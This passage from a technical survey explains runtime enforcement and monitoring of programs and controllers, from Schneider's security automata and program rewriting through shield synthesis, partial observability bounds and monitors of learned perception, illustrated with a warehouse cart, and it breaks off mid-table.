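Holding actions back works only if nothing needs their effects in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the reply. The enforcer cannot just simulate sending the email, because no reply would come.

The 2003 report also covers this case, with the requirement that the enforcer pass on each action of a compliant run before it considers the next one. If the program can attempt any sequence of actions, edit automata under this requirement can enforce only safety properties, the same as enforcers that just halt the program. Suppose a finite trace violates the rule but some continuation would repair it. The enforcer has to alter the trace now, in case the program stops. If the program then repairs the violation, the enforcer has altered a compliant run, which it must not do.

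A controller that steers a machine is mostly in this position. The cart's controller computes each command from the effects of earlier commands on the cart, so an enforcer cannot hold back a few seconds of commands and release them later. For such a controller, suppressing and inserting actions gives the enforcer better ways to respond to a violation, but it doesn't make liveness properties enforceable.

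The restriction is weaker if the enforcer can use prior knowledge about the program. For example, a tool may have inserted a "close all files" instruction at every exit of the program. The enforcer can then let the program open a file, even though the trace is non-compliant at that moment, because every complete run will close the file.

### Inserting checks into the program

Schneider's enforcer treats the program as a black box. A tool with access to the program's code can instead build the enforcer into the program before it runs. *SASI Enforcement of Security Policies* (Erlingsson and Schneider, 1999) describes two prototypes of such a tool, one that modifies Intel x86 assembly code and one that modifies Java bytecode, the code that Java programs are compiled to.

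SASI first places a copy of the security automaton in front of every instruction of the program. It then deletes from each copy the transitions that cannot apply to the instruction that follows, and translates what remains into code. For the policy "no *Send* after *FileRead*", most instructions end up with no added code. In front of each call that reads a file, SASI adds an instruction that sets a variable to 1. In front of each call that sends a message, it adds a test that halts the program unless the variable is still 0.

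Erlingsson and Schneider measured how much the x86 version slows programs when it enforces a rule that confines a program to its own memory. They compared it with MiSFIT, a specialised tool that enforces only this rule. The figures are running times relative to the unmodified program.

| Test program | SASI | MiSFIT |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-intensive page management | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Simulated disk | 1.7 | 1.6 |
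| Message digest (MD5) | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The Java version did better. Erlingsson and Schneider used it to reproduce the security checks built into Java 1.1 and found no statistical difference in overhead from the original. Their version can also skip checks that are certain to succeed, which the original always performs.

The measurements are good evidence that inserted checks can have acceptable overhead, but Erlingsson and Schneider did not think that either prototype could become a practical tool. Their rule language could not store a text string, so it was awkward to require that two operations use the same file name. Relevant events were also hard to recognise in x86 instructions. Machine code does not represent function calls explicitly, so the author of a rule had to reconstruct them from patterns of instructions. Java bytecode keeps the names of classes and methods, so it is better suited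 to rules about what an application does.

The x86 version also saved time by not checking memory accesses through a register that the compiler normally keeps pointed at valid memory. Erlingsson and Schneider themselves called this kind of shortcut "a questionable trade-off", and a program can exploit it to write outside its permitted memory.

### Rewriting the program

SASI's modifications reproduce a monitor inside the program, but a tool that rewrites programs can make other changes too. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, analysed what this adds. A rewriter *R* turns any program *M* into a program *R*(*M*) in finite time, before *M* runs. It enforces a policy if

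- *R*(*M*) satisfies the policy for every *M*, and
- whenever *M* already satisfies the policy, *R*(*M*) ≈ *M*.

These are soundness and transparency again, but for whole programs instead of single traces. The sign ≈ means that the two programs behave equivalently on every input.

The paper's main example is a directory that contains a secret file. The policy requires an untrusted program to behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. No execution monitor can enforce this policy because, like the information-flow rule above, it compares two possible runs. Running the program twice in parallel, with and without the file, does not help, because equivalent runs need not match step by step and the monitor might have to wait indefinitely to tell whether they differ.

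A rewriter can enforce the policy by changing every request for a directory listing so that the result omits the secret file. This prevents programs from reacting to the file without affecting those that would have ignored it. Enforcement doesn't require determining which programs would have reacted. In general, a rewriter can prevent violations even if it can't detect them.

Rewriting also has limits. Hamlen and colleagues prove that no rewriter can enforce the policy "there is at least one input on which the program halts" when two programs count as equivalent if they halt on the same inputs. Such a rewriter could decide whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which is impossible. Still, Hamlen's dissertation shows that rewriting can enforce strictly more policies than all other known approaches combined. It also presents a rewriter for Microsoft's .NET platform that comes with a formal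 proof that its output satisfies the policy.

In the same analysis, Hamlen and colleagues corrected Schneider's account of monitors. The rule that a program must never terminate meets all three of Schneider's conditions, because any violation shows at a definite moment and is permanent. But an enforcer that can only terminate the program cannot enforce this rule, because doing so would break it. Hamlen and colleagues therefore count the enforcer's interventions as part of the behaviour that has to comply.

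### What the limiter guarantees on the cart

The choice of intervention matters on the cart too. Suppose the controller tries to send the commands 1.4, 1.9, 3.0 and 1.2. Each of the following enforcers is sound and transparent for "no command above 2.0":

| Response to the command of 3.0 | Commands that reach the motor drive |
|---|---|
| Halt the controller | 1.4, 1.9 |
| Suppress the command | 1.4, 1.9, 1.2 |
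| Replace it with 2.0 | 1.4, 1.9, 2.0, 1.2 |
| Insert a command of 0, then halt the controller | 1.4, 1.9, 0 |

Transparency only concerns traces that already comply, so it does not favour any of these, and the engineer has to choose based on the machine. Halting the controller, the standard response in Schneider's model, is the worst option here because the cart would keep rolling at the last command, 1.9 m/s, as it would after the crash in the first section. Replacing the command keeps the cart under control, and inserting a stop is reasonable if a command of 3.0 suggests that the controller is seriously broken.

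Cutting the command to 2.0 is also exact. The limiter reads the command before it goes out and can change it to any value, so it can allow 2.0 and block 2.01. Unlike the brake box, it needs no margin between the point where it intervenes and the point it has to avoid.

This exactness applies only to commands, because the trace in the theorems contains only the actions that pass through the enforcer. It does not include the speed of the wheels, so the limiter still enforces its rule exactly when the cart exceeds the speed limit on the downhill slope.

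Even the guarantee about commands depends on several assumptions:

- Every relevant action passes through the enforcer, with no bypass like the cart's maintenance routine.
- The enforcer has full control over these actions, so it can prevent each of them and can perform any action it needs to insert, even one that requires a password.
- If the enforcer holds actions back, their effects can wait, and an action does the same thing late as it would have done on time.
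- The program cannot tamper with the enforcer's code or its stored state.

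## When the monitor cannot stop or delay an action

The enforcers in the previous section could prevent every relevant action. Schneider noticed that this is impossible for some rules about time. Suppose nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a shared printer. Like other rules with a deadline, this is a safety property, but an enforcer that halts programs cannot enforce it, because the rule is broken by the passing of time, which continues even when the program is halted.

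If the rule instead limits the wait to 60 execution steps, the enforcer can uphold it by halting the program before step 61. The person waiting still gets no printer, so the enforceable rule is a poor substitute for the original.

### Controllable and only-observable actions

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues built a theory on this observation. They call an action controllable if the enforcer can prevent it, and only-observable if the enforcer can see but not prevent it. Clock ticks and failures are only-observable. So are many administrative changes, such as a manager giving a user a new role when the enforcer guards only one part of the system.

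This enforcer, like Schneider's, terminates the system just before a controllable action that would break the rule. In a variant of the model, the system first requests permission, and the enforcer can block the action without ending the run. If the action is only-observable, the enforcer detects the violation but cannot prevent it.

Basin and colleagues compare two rules:

- **Lockout:** after a *fail*, there must be no *login* for at least 3 time units.
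- **Deadline:** after a *request*, a *deliver* must follow within 3 time units, unless the system stops first.

The system sends the enforcer a *tick* whenever a time unit ends. Since a failure or request can come just before a tick, only the fourth tick shows that 3 full units have passed. The actions *tick* and *fail* are only-observable, and the others are controllable. This is how the lockout rule works when the system asks for permission:

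| Next action | Would the trace comply? | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| *fail* | yes | notes it |
| *tick* | yes | counts 1 |
| *login* | no | refuses |
| *tick*, *tick*, *tick* | yes | counts to 4 |
| *login* | yes | allows |

The deadline rule goes wrong if the delivery does not come:

| Next action | Would the trace comply? | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| *request* | yes | allows |
| *tick*, *tick*, *tick* | yes | counts to 3 |
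| *tick* | no | detects the violation but cannot prevent it |

Terminating the system after the third tick could violate transparency by interrupting a compliant run, because the delivery might still have come in time. Refusing every request would satisfy the rule, but it would also block the requests that the system would have served on time.

The cart from the first section has rules of both kinds. An enforcer that can only block commands can enforce "no drive command for three seconds after an emergency stop" but not "the cart stands still within one second of an obstacle appearing". It cannot prevent the obstacle from appearing or the second from passing, and blocking commands does not stop a moving cart, because the drive holds its last command if no new one arrives.

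### A stricter definition of safety

In the ordinary definition of a safety property, every violating run has a finite beginning that is already beyond repair. Basin and colleagues add that this beginning must not end in an only-observable action:

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ there is an *i* such that σᵢ does not end in an only-observable action and, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ *P*

The definition considers only traces that can actually occur, which here means that time never stops.

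The lockout rule passes this test because every violation happens at a *login*. The deadline rule fails it. In the trace *request*, *tick*, *tick*, *tick*, *tick*, the only beginnings that do not end in a tick are the empty trace and *request* alone, and a prompt delivery could still follow either.

Basin and colleagues prove that an enforcer of this kind exists for a rule if and only if

- the rule is a safety property in the stricter sense,
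- a computer can decide whether any given finite trace is the beginning of a compliant one, and
- the empty trace complies.

Unlike Schneider's conditions, these are sufficient as well as necessary. If every action is controllable, the first condition reduces to the ordinary definition of safety.

### Checking a rule in advance

If a rule is a deterministic state machine, an engineer can easily check whether it is enforceable before building anything. The rule is unenforceable if a compliant run can reach a state from which an action the monitor can observe but not stop or delay leads to a violation. The deadline rule has such a state, after a request and three ticks, so the monitor cannot enforce it.

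For other ways of writing rules, the difficulty varies:

| The rule is written as | Deciding whether it is enforceable |
|---|---|
| A finite-state automaton, possibly nondeterministic | PSPACE-complete |
| An LTL formula | PSPACE-complete |
| An LTL formula with time limits | EXPSPACE-complete |
| A pushdown automaton | undecidable |

PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input. All known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case. EXPSPACE-complete problems can require exponential memory. A pushdown automaton is a finite-state machine with a stack, and it can describe any context-free language. No algorithm can decide enforceability for all rules described by pushdown automata.

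Basin and colleagues give an example of a rule that needs a stack. After a failure, the system must undo all its earlier actions in reverse order before it continues. One can work out by hand whether this particular rule is enforceable. If the enforcer can prevent failures, it is. If not, a second failure during the undoing breaks the rule, and the enforcer can only observe that failure.

For the first three rows of the table, a positive answer also yields an enforcer. This enforcer tracks which states of the automaton are still possible, discards those from which no compliant run can follow, and terminates the system if a controllable action would leave no possible states.

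### Supervisory control

Control theorists had already drawn a similar distinction in the 1980s, when Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed supervisory control, a theory of systems that move from one discrete event to the next, such as factory lines. A supervisor watches the system, called the plant, and can disable some events, such as the start of a machine, but not others, such as a breakdown.

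Let *L* be the set of finite event sequences that the plant can produce, and *K* the set of all beginnings of acceptable ones. Ramadge and Wonham call *K* controllable if, for every sequence *s* in *K* and every uncontrollable event *u*,

*su* ∈ *L* ⇒ *su* ∈ *K*

The condition requires that, if the plant has behaved acceptably so far, no event the supervisor cannot disable can make its behaviour unacceptable. Basin and colleagues mention control theory only in passing, but their proof uses practically the same condition, with only-observable actions in place of uncontrollable events.

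The theories differ mainly in what they assume about the system. Security enforcement usually treats the program as a black box that might do anything next, while supervisory control starts with a model of the plant. If a rule is not controllable, supervisory control theory gives the largest part of the rule that is controllable. Under the deadline rule, a supervisor that has no model and can only disable events would have to refuse every request. If a model shows that deliveries take at most two ticks while fewer than ten requests are waiting, the supervisor only needs to refuse requests when the queue is full. This is far more permissive, but the guarantee then depends on the model being accurate.

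### Inserting an action in time

Some monitors cannot stop an action but can add one. The cart's brake box can apply the brake but cannot cancel a motor command. Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, therefore sort actions by two separate abilities:

| | Monitor can suppress it | Monitor cannot suppress it |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitor can insert it** | Opening a file | A delay before processing a request |
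| **Monitor cannot insert it** | Sending an email, decrypting a file | A clock tick |

(Khoury and Hallé reserve the word "controllable" for actions that the monitor can both suppress and insert. Here it keeps the wider meaning of any action that the monitor can prevent.)

The earlier theories are special cases. Schneider's enforcer can suppress any action but cannot insert any. The edit automata of Ligatti and colleagues can suppress or insert any action. The enforcer of Basin and colleagues can suppress only some actions and cannot insert any, a restriction that *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* also points out.

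Khoury and Hallé prove that giving a monitor more control over an action never reduces the set of rules it can enforce. A monitor that can only observe can enforce only the rule that allows everything. They also narrow an earlier result by showing that an enforcer can hold a transaction back until it is complete only if it can both suppress and insert every action it has to hold.

A monitor that can only insert actions can still enforce some safety properties. For the rule "never *a* twice in a row", it can insert a different action after each *a*. This also changes runs that already comply, so the monitor counts as transparent only if the added actions do no harm.

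Insertion also makes the deadline rule enforceable if the enforcer can perform the delivery itself. The enforcer then waits until after the third tick and delivers before the fourth, without a program action to respond to. Hublet, Lima and colleagues call such enforcers proactive in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025). When the program reports events, their enforcer can suppress some of them and cause others. As time passes, it can also cause events when the program has reported none, but there is then nothing to suppress. Their tool, EnfGuard, enforced realistic policies in six benchmarks.

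Whether an enforcer can cause an action depends on the system. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024), which concerns the European Union's data protection law, therefore requires every specification to list what the enforcer can observe, cause and suppress. For example, software with access to a database can delete a customer's record before a legal deadline, but it cannot make a parcel arrive.

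### Controllers that must produce an output at every step

Many controllers read their inputs and set their outputs at every clock step. A traffic light always shows something, and the cart's motor drive always acts on some command. An enforcer for such a controller cannot hold an output back, because whatever the lights show in the meantime is also an output. It also cannot halt the controller or insert an extra step. It has to replace a bad output within the same step, without any information about the next inputs.

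*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for generating enforcers of this kind, called shields. A shield reads the controller's inputs and outputs and passes the outputs on, correcting them where necessary. The method needs only the rules and no information about how the controller works, so it also suits parts bought from other manufacturers.

Their main example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road, with three rules:

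1. The two roads never have green at the same time.
2. When an emergency vehicle approaches, both roads have red.
3. Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both have red.

A shield that always showed red to both roads would satisfy all three, but no car would ever cross. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require the shield to deviate from the controller's output only if necessary, and as little as possible.

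To determine when a correction is necessary, the method treats the problem as a game in which the shield chooses outputs and its opponent chooses inputs. It computes all states from which the shield can keep the rules whatever inputs follow. The shield intervenes when the controller's output would lead outside this set, which can happen before a rule is broken. In one example, a wrong output leads to a state in which the next input alone decides whether the rule is broken. The shield cannot change inputs, so it has to correct the output one step earlier.

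Bloem and colleagues tested the traffic-light shield on a controller with two deliberate bugs. These are the relevant steps:

| Step | Emergency vehicle | Controller's output (highway, farm road) | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | red, green | red, green |
| 7 | no | green, red | **red, red** |
| 8 | no | green, red | green, red |
| 12 | yes | red, green | **red, red** |
| 13 | no | red, red | red, red |

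At step 7, the controller skipped the red phase. The shield could have kept the farm road green instead, which would also have been legal. But then the controller would again have switched directly at step 8, and the shield would have had to correct that step too.

After a correction, it is unclear which state the next output should be judged from. At step 7, both "red, red" and "red, green" would have been acceptable, so the shield tracks both and drops one when a later output rules it out. It counts a new violation only if an output is wrong under every remaining possibility.

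### The *k*-step rule

Under some rules, a shield needs more than one step to recover from a bad output. Bloem and colleagues therefore allow a shield to deviate for at most *k* consecutive steps, including the step of the violation. If the controller commits a second violation during this recovery period, the shield permanently enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the rules but no longer keeps its output close to the controller's. The synthesis procedure starts with *k* = 1 and increases *k* until it finds a shield. The traffic-light shield needs only *k* = 1, and a shield with *k* = 1 never enters fail-safe mode.

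For some rules, no finite *k* works. Suppose a controller must either keep signal 1 on and signal 2 off forever, or keep signal 1 off forever. If it begins with both signals on, the shield must choose one of the two patterns. If the controller then follows the other pattern, the shield must override it at every step for the rest of the run because of a single initial mistake.

The *k*-step rule assumes that violations are rare. *Specification and Optimal Reactive Synthesis of Run-time Enforcement Shields* (2019) reports that Wu and colleagues criticised these shields for handling bursts of errors badly and proposed a shield that minimises the deviation at each step instead. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant of their method that treats a second violation like the first. A shield in fail-safe mode still keeps the rules, so the criticism concerns how much of the controller's useful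 behaviour survives.

Synthesis time is a more serious limit because it can grow exponentially with the number of states in the rules. Synthesizing the traffic-light shield took a fraction of a second, but for a component that controls access to a computer's internal bus, synthesis had produced no shield after an hour for three of nine combinations of rules.

### Enforcing rules about inputs

Shields do not change inputs, but some rules concern them, such as the rule from the previous section that a server must answer a request before it accepts another on the same port. Aceto, Cassar and colleagues (2022), in *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties*, study monitors that enforce such rules from the server's side, because the machines that send the requests are often inaccessible.

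The same operations have different effects on inputs and outputs. The monitor blocks an output by suppressing it, and blocks an input by hiding the port so that the request cannot get through. If the server then waits for an input that never comes, the monitor can insert a default one to unblock the server. The monitor can also accept a request that the server cannot take and then discard it, which makes it look to the sender as if the server had received the request.

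Aceto and colleagues prove that blocking actions in this way is enough to enforce every safety property their logic can express. But the logic excludes rules that restrict which values an input may carry, because the server can decide when to read a request but the sender decides what is in it.

*Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) lets the enforcer edit both the input and the output at each step. A rule is then enforceable if and only if every state that does not violate it has at least one pair of input and output that leads to a state that also does not violate it. Shielding is harder because a shield needs a suitable output for every possible input.

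Editing inputs works for requests and other data, but it is less useful for sensor readings. An enforcer on the cart could replace the reading "obstacle ahead" with "path clear", and the trace the controller receives would satisfy a rule about inputs, but the obstacle would still be there. If a rule concerns the physical world, the enforcer has to find an acceptable output for whatever actually happens.

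### Acting between two clock ticks

Shields and synchronous enforcers act once per step, but a car keeps moving between steps. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by expressing rules as hybrid automata. A hybrid automaton has a finite number of modes, such as "accelerate" and "cruise", and each mode has equations for how quantities like speed and distance change over time. The enforcer can use these equations to calculate when the car would break a rule, and act at that moment.

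Their example is a cruise control with a faulty controller that issues one command per second. The car has to stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front, which drives at a constant 50 km/h. At the start, the distance is 95 metres and the rear car is the slower one. Without an enforcer, the controller accelerates too much and the distance eventually falls below 10 metres. With the enforcer, the run goes as follows:

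| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Controller's command | What the enforcer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 98.9 | accelerate | holds the command back |
| 1.29 | 100.0 | none | releases it |
| 5.22 | 100.0 | none | inserts "cruise" |
| 9.00 | 79.2 | accelerate | suppresses the command |
| 10.67 | 70.0 | none | inserts "decelerate" |

After 15 seconds, the car is 55.6 metres behind the other and still slowing down. An enforcer limited to whole seconds could not have inserted "cruise" at 5.22 seconds or "decelerate" at 10.67 seconds, and would have had to act at the whole second before or after. The enforcer can delay a command here because accelerating 0.29 seconds late does no harm, whereas braking late would do harm.

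The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per event on average, which is fast enough for a controller that issues one command per second. The evidence is limited to this kind of simulated scenario, and the method works only for classes of hybrid automata whose reachable states a computer can calculate.

Sarwar and colleagues consider a rule enforceable if, in every permitted state, some action leads to another permitted state. Taken literally, this condition is too weak. It always holds, because their model always allows the action "do nothing", which leaves the state unchanged at that instant. If an automaton permitted a car to be 10.1 metres behind another and closing fast, the rule would count as enforceable even though no brake could prevent the violation. The automaton's thresholds, such as the 100 and 70 metres in the example, provide the protection. Sarwar and colleagues derived them from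 a curve of safe speeds at each distance, which depends on how hard the car can brake.

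## When the monitor cannot see the state that matters

The monitors in the previous section could not stop every action, but they could observe everything their rules mentioned, which many monitors cannot do. Suppose the warehouse adds a second rule that the cart must not exceed 0.5 m/s within three metres of a person. The brake box measures only wheel speed. If the cart is moving at 1.5 m/s, the box should brake when a worker is next to it and do nothing when the aisle is empty. The sensor reading is the same in both cases, so any response is wrong in one of them, whatever algorithm the box uses.

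A working controller slows the cart near people, but the monitor is there for the times when the controller has missed someone. The cart then moves just as it would in an empty aisle, so its speed doesn't show that a person is nearby.

### Traces that look alike

Supervisory control theory has an exact condition for this problem, called observability, which Feng Lin and Murray Wonham formulated in 1988. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, explain it with "lookalike" traces, which become identical once we delete the events that the supervisor cannot see. With *L* (the traces the plant can produce) and *K* (the beginnings of acceptable ones) as in the previous section, *K* is observable if, for all lookalikes *s* and *s′* in *K* and every event σ,

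*s*σ ∈ *K* and *s′*σ ∈ *L* ⇒ *s′*σ ∈ *K*

In words, if an event is acceptable after one trace, it must also be acceptable after every lookalike trace in which it can occur.

Two traces show that the cart's new rule fails this test. Let *enter* mean that a person steps into the aisle, which the supervisor can neither detect nor prevent. Let *fast* mean a command above 0.5 m/s, which the supervisor can detect and block. Simplified, the rule forbids *fast* after *enter*.

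| Trace so far | What the supervisor has seen | Is *fast* acceptable next? |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | nothing | yes |
| *enter* | nothing | no |

The rule passes the controllability test from the previous section, because *enter* never breaks it and the supervisor can block every *fast*. But the supervisor cannot determine which occurrences of *fast* to block. A supervisor that permits exactly the behaviour in *K* exists if and only if *K* is both controllable and observable.

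A rule that fails controllability always has a largest part that a supervisor can still enforce, but a rule that fails observability may have several good compromises and no best one. Suppose the supervisor can lock the door to the aisle but cannot see whether anyone has walked through it. It can lock the door and allow fast driving, or leave the door open and forbid fast driving. Both options are safe and each permits something the other forbids, but allowing an open door and fast driving together would break the rule.

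The survey *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) cites algorithms that find a maximally permissive supervisor, one that cannot be loosened without breaking the rule. There can be more than one such supervisor, as the door example shows. Cai and colleagues instead propose a stricter form of observability that always leaves a single largest part of the allowed behavior, which in the door example is the open door with slow driving. Their condition still generally permits more than normality, an older condition under which a supervisor may never block an event it cannot see.

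### The price of ambiguity

Observability is all or nothing, whereas most sensors give at least some information. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, a paper mainly about guarantees that survive replacing the controller, calculate what partial information can achieve. In their model, the monitor decides before each step which actions to permit. Take an action *a* that is safe in state *x* but unsafe in state *x′*. The theorem relates three numbers:

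- **Risk (α):** in state *x′*, the monitor permits an unsafe action with probability at most α.
- **Lost usefulness (β):** in state *x*, the monitor permits *a* with probability at least 1 − β.
- **Distinguishability (δ):** this is the total variation distance between the monitor's observations in the two states. For any set of possible observations, we can compare its probability in *x* with its probability in *x′*, and δ is the largest difference we can find. It is 0 if the observations have the same distribution in both states and 1 if a single look always settles which state it is.

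The theorem is that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

To prove this, let *p* be the probability that the monitor permits *a* in state *x*, and *p′* the probability that it does so in *x′*. The usefulness requirement gives *p* ≥ 1 − β. Permitting *a* in *x′* is a mistake, so *p′* ≤ α. The decision depends only on the observations and perhaps on random numbers the monitor draws itself, so *p* and *p′* can differ by at most δ. Therefore 1 − β ≤ *p* ≤ *p′* + δ ≤ α + δ.

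If δ is 0.2 and we require 95% usefulness, the risk in the bad state is at least 1 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.75. A motion sensor has this δ if it goes off 25% of the time when a person is near and 5% of the time when nobody is. A monitor that brakes whenever the sensor goes off lets the cart continue in 95% of empty aisles and in 75% of encounters with people. No other rule based on this sensor achieves a lower risk at 95% usefulness.

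| Distinguishability δ | Minimum risk at 95% usefulness | Minimum risk at 50% usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 |

The brake box is in the first row because the wheel speed does not depend on whether the controller has missed someone. If the box lets the cart drive at 1.5 m/s in 95% of empty aisles, it also lets the cart pass 95% of missed people at that speed. A monitor needs a δ of at least 0.94 to combine 95% usefulness with a 1% risk.

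Repeated measurements can raise δ, but slowly. For sensors with a linear response and Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues derive an upper limit on δ that grows with the square root of the number of readings. If the limit is 0.02 for one reading, reaching 0.94 takes at least 2,209 readings, or nearly four minutes at ten readings a second, long after the cart would have passed the worker. If δ is 0 for every measurement the monitor could make, more readings don't help. Wan and colleagues call this the statistical form of the older condition on lookalike traces.

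### Acting safely without knowing

The theorem rules out resolving the ambiguity while the system runs, but not safe operation. Wan and colleagues list three ways to avoid having to resolve it at runtime.

The first is to exclude the bad state in advance, for example by fencing off the aisle. The speed-only monitor is then good enough, but the guarantee depends on the fence. The second is to permit only actions that are safe in every state the system might be in. The cart would then never exceed 0.5 m/s, and a 60-metre aisle would take two minutes instead of 30 seconds. If no action is safe in all of those states, the monitor has to hand control to a separately verified fallback, such as a controlled stop.

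Extra sensors reduce these costs by narrowing down the possible states. Suppose a light beam across the aisle's only door registers each person who passes, but not their direction. The monitor can track how many people may be inside:

| Event | People who may be in the aisle | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| A worker checks that the aisle is empty | 0 | 2.0 m/s |
| First crossing | 1 | 0.5 m/s |
| Second crossing | 0 or 2 | 0.5 m/s |
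| Third crossing | 1 or 3 | 0.5 m/s |
| Fourth crossing | 0, 2 or 4 | 0.5 m/s |

After the first crossing, the monitor cannot tell whether the aisle is empty, so the cart has to crawl until someone checks the aisle again. A second beam behind the first would show the direction of each crossing and keep the count exact. The cart keeps the rule with either set-up as long as the beams miss nobody, so the second beam makes it faster but no safer.

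Noisy sensors rarely allow this kind of certainty. A statistical method can instead calculate a set that contains the true state throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Γ. Wan and colleagues show that if the monitor permits only actions that are safe everywhere in that set, the probability of a violation is at most Γ + η, where η accounts for the chance that the safety argument made at design time, including the one for the fallback, does not hold.

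Γ is easy to underestimate. If the state consists of 13 independent quantities and the monitor calculates a 95% interval for each, all 13 intervals are correct at once only about 51% of the time. The error probabilities also add up over time. If the set misses the true state with probability 0.001 at each decision and a cart makes ten decisions a second, the bound on the probability of at least one miss reaches 1 after 100 seconds, so it no longer guarantees anything.

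### Invisible events

Monitors that only report can also return an inconclusive verdict when they cannot see enough of the state. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), define verdicts in terms of knowledge. The monitor uses a model of the system to determine which runs fit its observations, and gives a definite verdict only if the property holds in all of these runs or fails in all of them. A verdict can therefore be inconclusive because the observations don't determine what has already happened, as well as because the future is open, which was the only reason in the scheme of Bauer and colleagues.

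Bollig applies this to errors that the monitor cannot see directly. Whether it can infer them depends on what the system does afterwards. Suppose a healthy component sends a heartbeat signal at every step:

| What follows the invisible error | When the monitor can know |
|---|---|
| The heartbeats continue as before | Never |
| The heartbeat is missing at the step of the error | Immediately |
| Two steps later, an alarm signal replaces the heartbeats | After two steps |
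| An alarm signal comes eventually, after any finite delay | Eventually, with no limit on the delay |

In the second row, the monitor must count steps to detect the gap. In the last row, the monitor detects every error, but that is not enough for a brake that has to act before the cart reaches the wall.

### Lost and uncertain events

A monitor can also miss events it would normally see. Networks drop messages, and an overloaded system may skip some of its monitoring. In *Monitoring with uncertainty*, Bartocci and Grosu (2013) discuss sampling, which deliberately leaves some events unprocessed to reduce overhead.

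Some violations are certain despite the gaps. Kushwaha, Purandare and Dwyer (2020), in *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams*, use a common programming rule as their example. A program creates an iterator, which goes through the elements of a collection one by one. If the program then updates the collection, it must not use the iterator to access another element. Suppose the program creates an iterator, accesses two elements, updates the collection and accesses another element. The monitor loses the first two accesses and knows only that two events are missing. It tracks every situation the program could be in:

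| Monitor receives | Possible situations |
|---|---|
| *create* | not updated |
| two unknown events | not updated, updated or already violated |
| *update* | updated or already violated |
| *access* | violated |

Whatever the missing events were, the program has broken the rule, so the monitor can report it. If the update had been among the missing events, the remaining events would also fit a compliant run, and the monitor would have to report no violation. Kushwaha and colleagues prove that their construction detects as many violations as possible without ever raising a false alarm.

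An enforcer has to use the same list of situations differently. Suppose the program attempts an access right after the gap. A monitor that reports a violation only when it is certain lets the access pass, but an enforcer that must prevent every violation has to block it, because the missing events may include an update. Lost events therefore cause the monitor to miss some violations and the enforcer to block some useful behaviour.

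A monitor should treat imprecise measurements similarly. If the cart's speed is known only to be between 1.9 and 2.1 m/s, the verdict on the 2.0 m/s limit is inconclusive, but if the range is 1.6 to 1.8 m/s, the cart is certainly compliant. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (2019) presents a method that automatically carries this imprecision, and gaps in the trace, through the monitor's calculations, so any definite verdict is still correct.

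Other methods estimate the probabilities of the missing events. According to *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024), work on gaps in traces often takes this approach. If each of the two missing events in the iterator example is an update with probability 0.1 and otherwise an access, the chance that they were an update followed by an access is 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%. This is more informative than "inconclusive", but it depends on the 0.1 figure and on the assumption that the two events are independent.

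All of these methods assume that the monitor can detect that events may be missing. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* (2026) considers a central monitor that must give its verdict by a deadline, even if relevant events have been suppressed. A computer whose connection to the monitor is blocked keeps running and producing events, so evidence that it is running does not show that its events have arrived. The monitor instead needs to check whether the computer has produced events that have not arrived.

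### Monitors that depend on learned perception

A sensor that detects people would solve the cart's problem, but detecting people is harder than measuring speed. The literature survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an emergency braking system that should stop a car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser measures distances but cannot tell the two apart, and a car that stopped for every object would be of little use. A camera image contains the necessary information, but no simple rule about pixel values can extract it. The monitor therefore has to rely on a neural network trained on examples, and such networks can be wrong with high confidence.

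Engineers can add a second monitor that checks the network. Ferreira and colleagues sort these monitors mainly by what they examine, which may be the network's input, its internal activations, its output or data from other sensors. An output monitor might look for objects that flicker in and out of successive video frames. A monitor with a second camera can compare two views of the same scene. If the network finds an object in only one view, it may have missed it in the other. Comparisons with other sensors work well for checking position and shape but are less useful for telling a car from a truck.

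### Why "unfamiliar" does not mean "wrong"

Much research on such monitors concerns out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that differ from the network's training data. Networks tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs, but a network trained on pictures of people in summer clothes may still recognise someone in a winter coat, and it may miss a half-hidden person in a picture that resembles its training data. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it detects the network's errors.

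Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured the difference on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of runways it had not seen in training, and it was wrong on about 20% of them. They then tried three monitors. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were within the range the system was designed for. Another compared the image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the training images. The last compared the network's internal activations with those recorded during correct detections. The following percentages are calculated from their results:

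| Monitor | Rejected among images the network got wrong | Rejected among images it got right |
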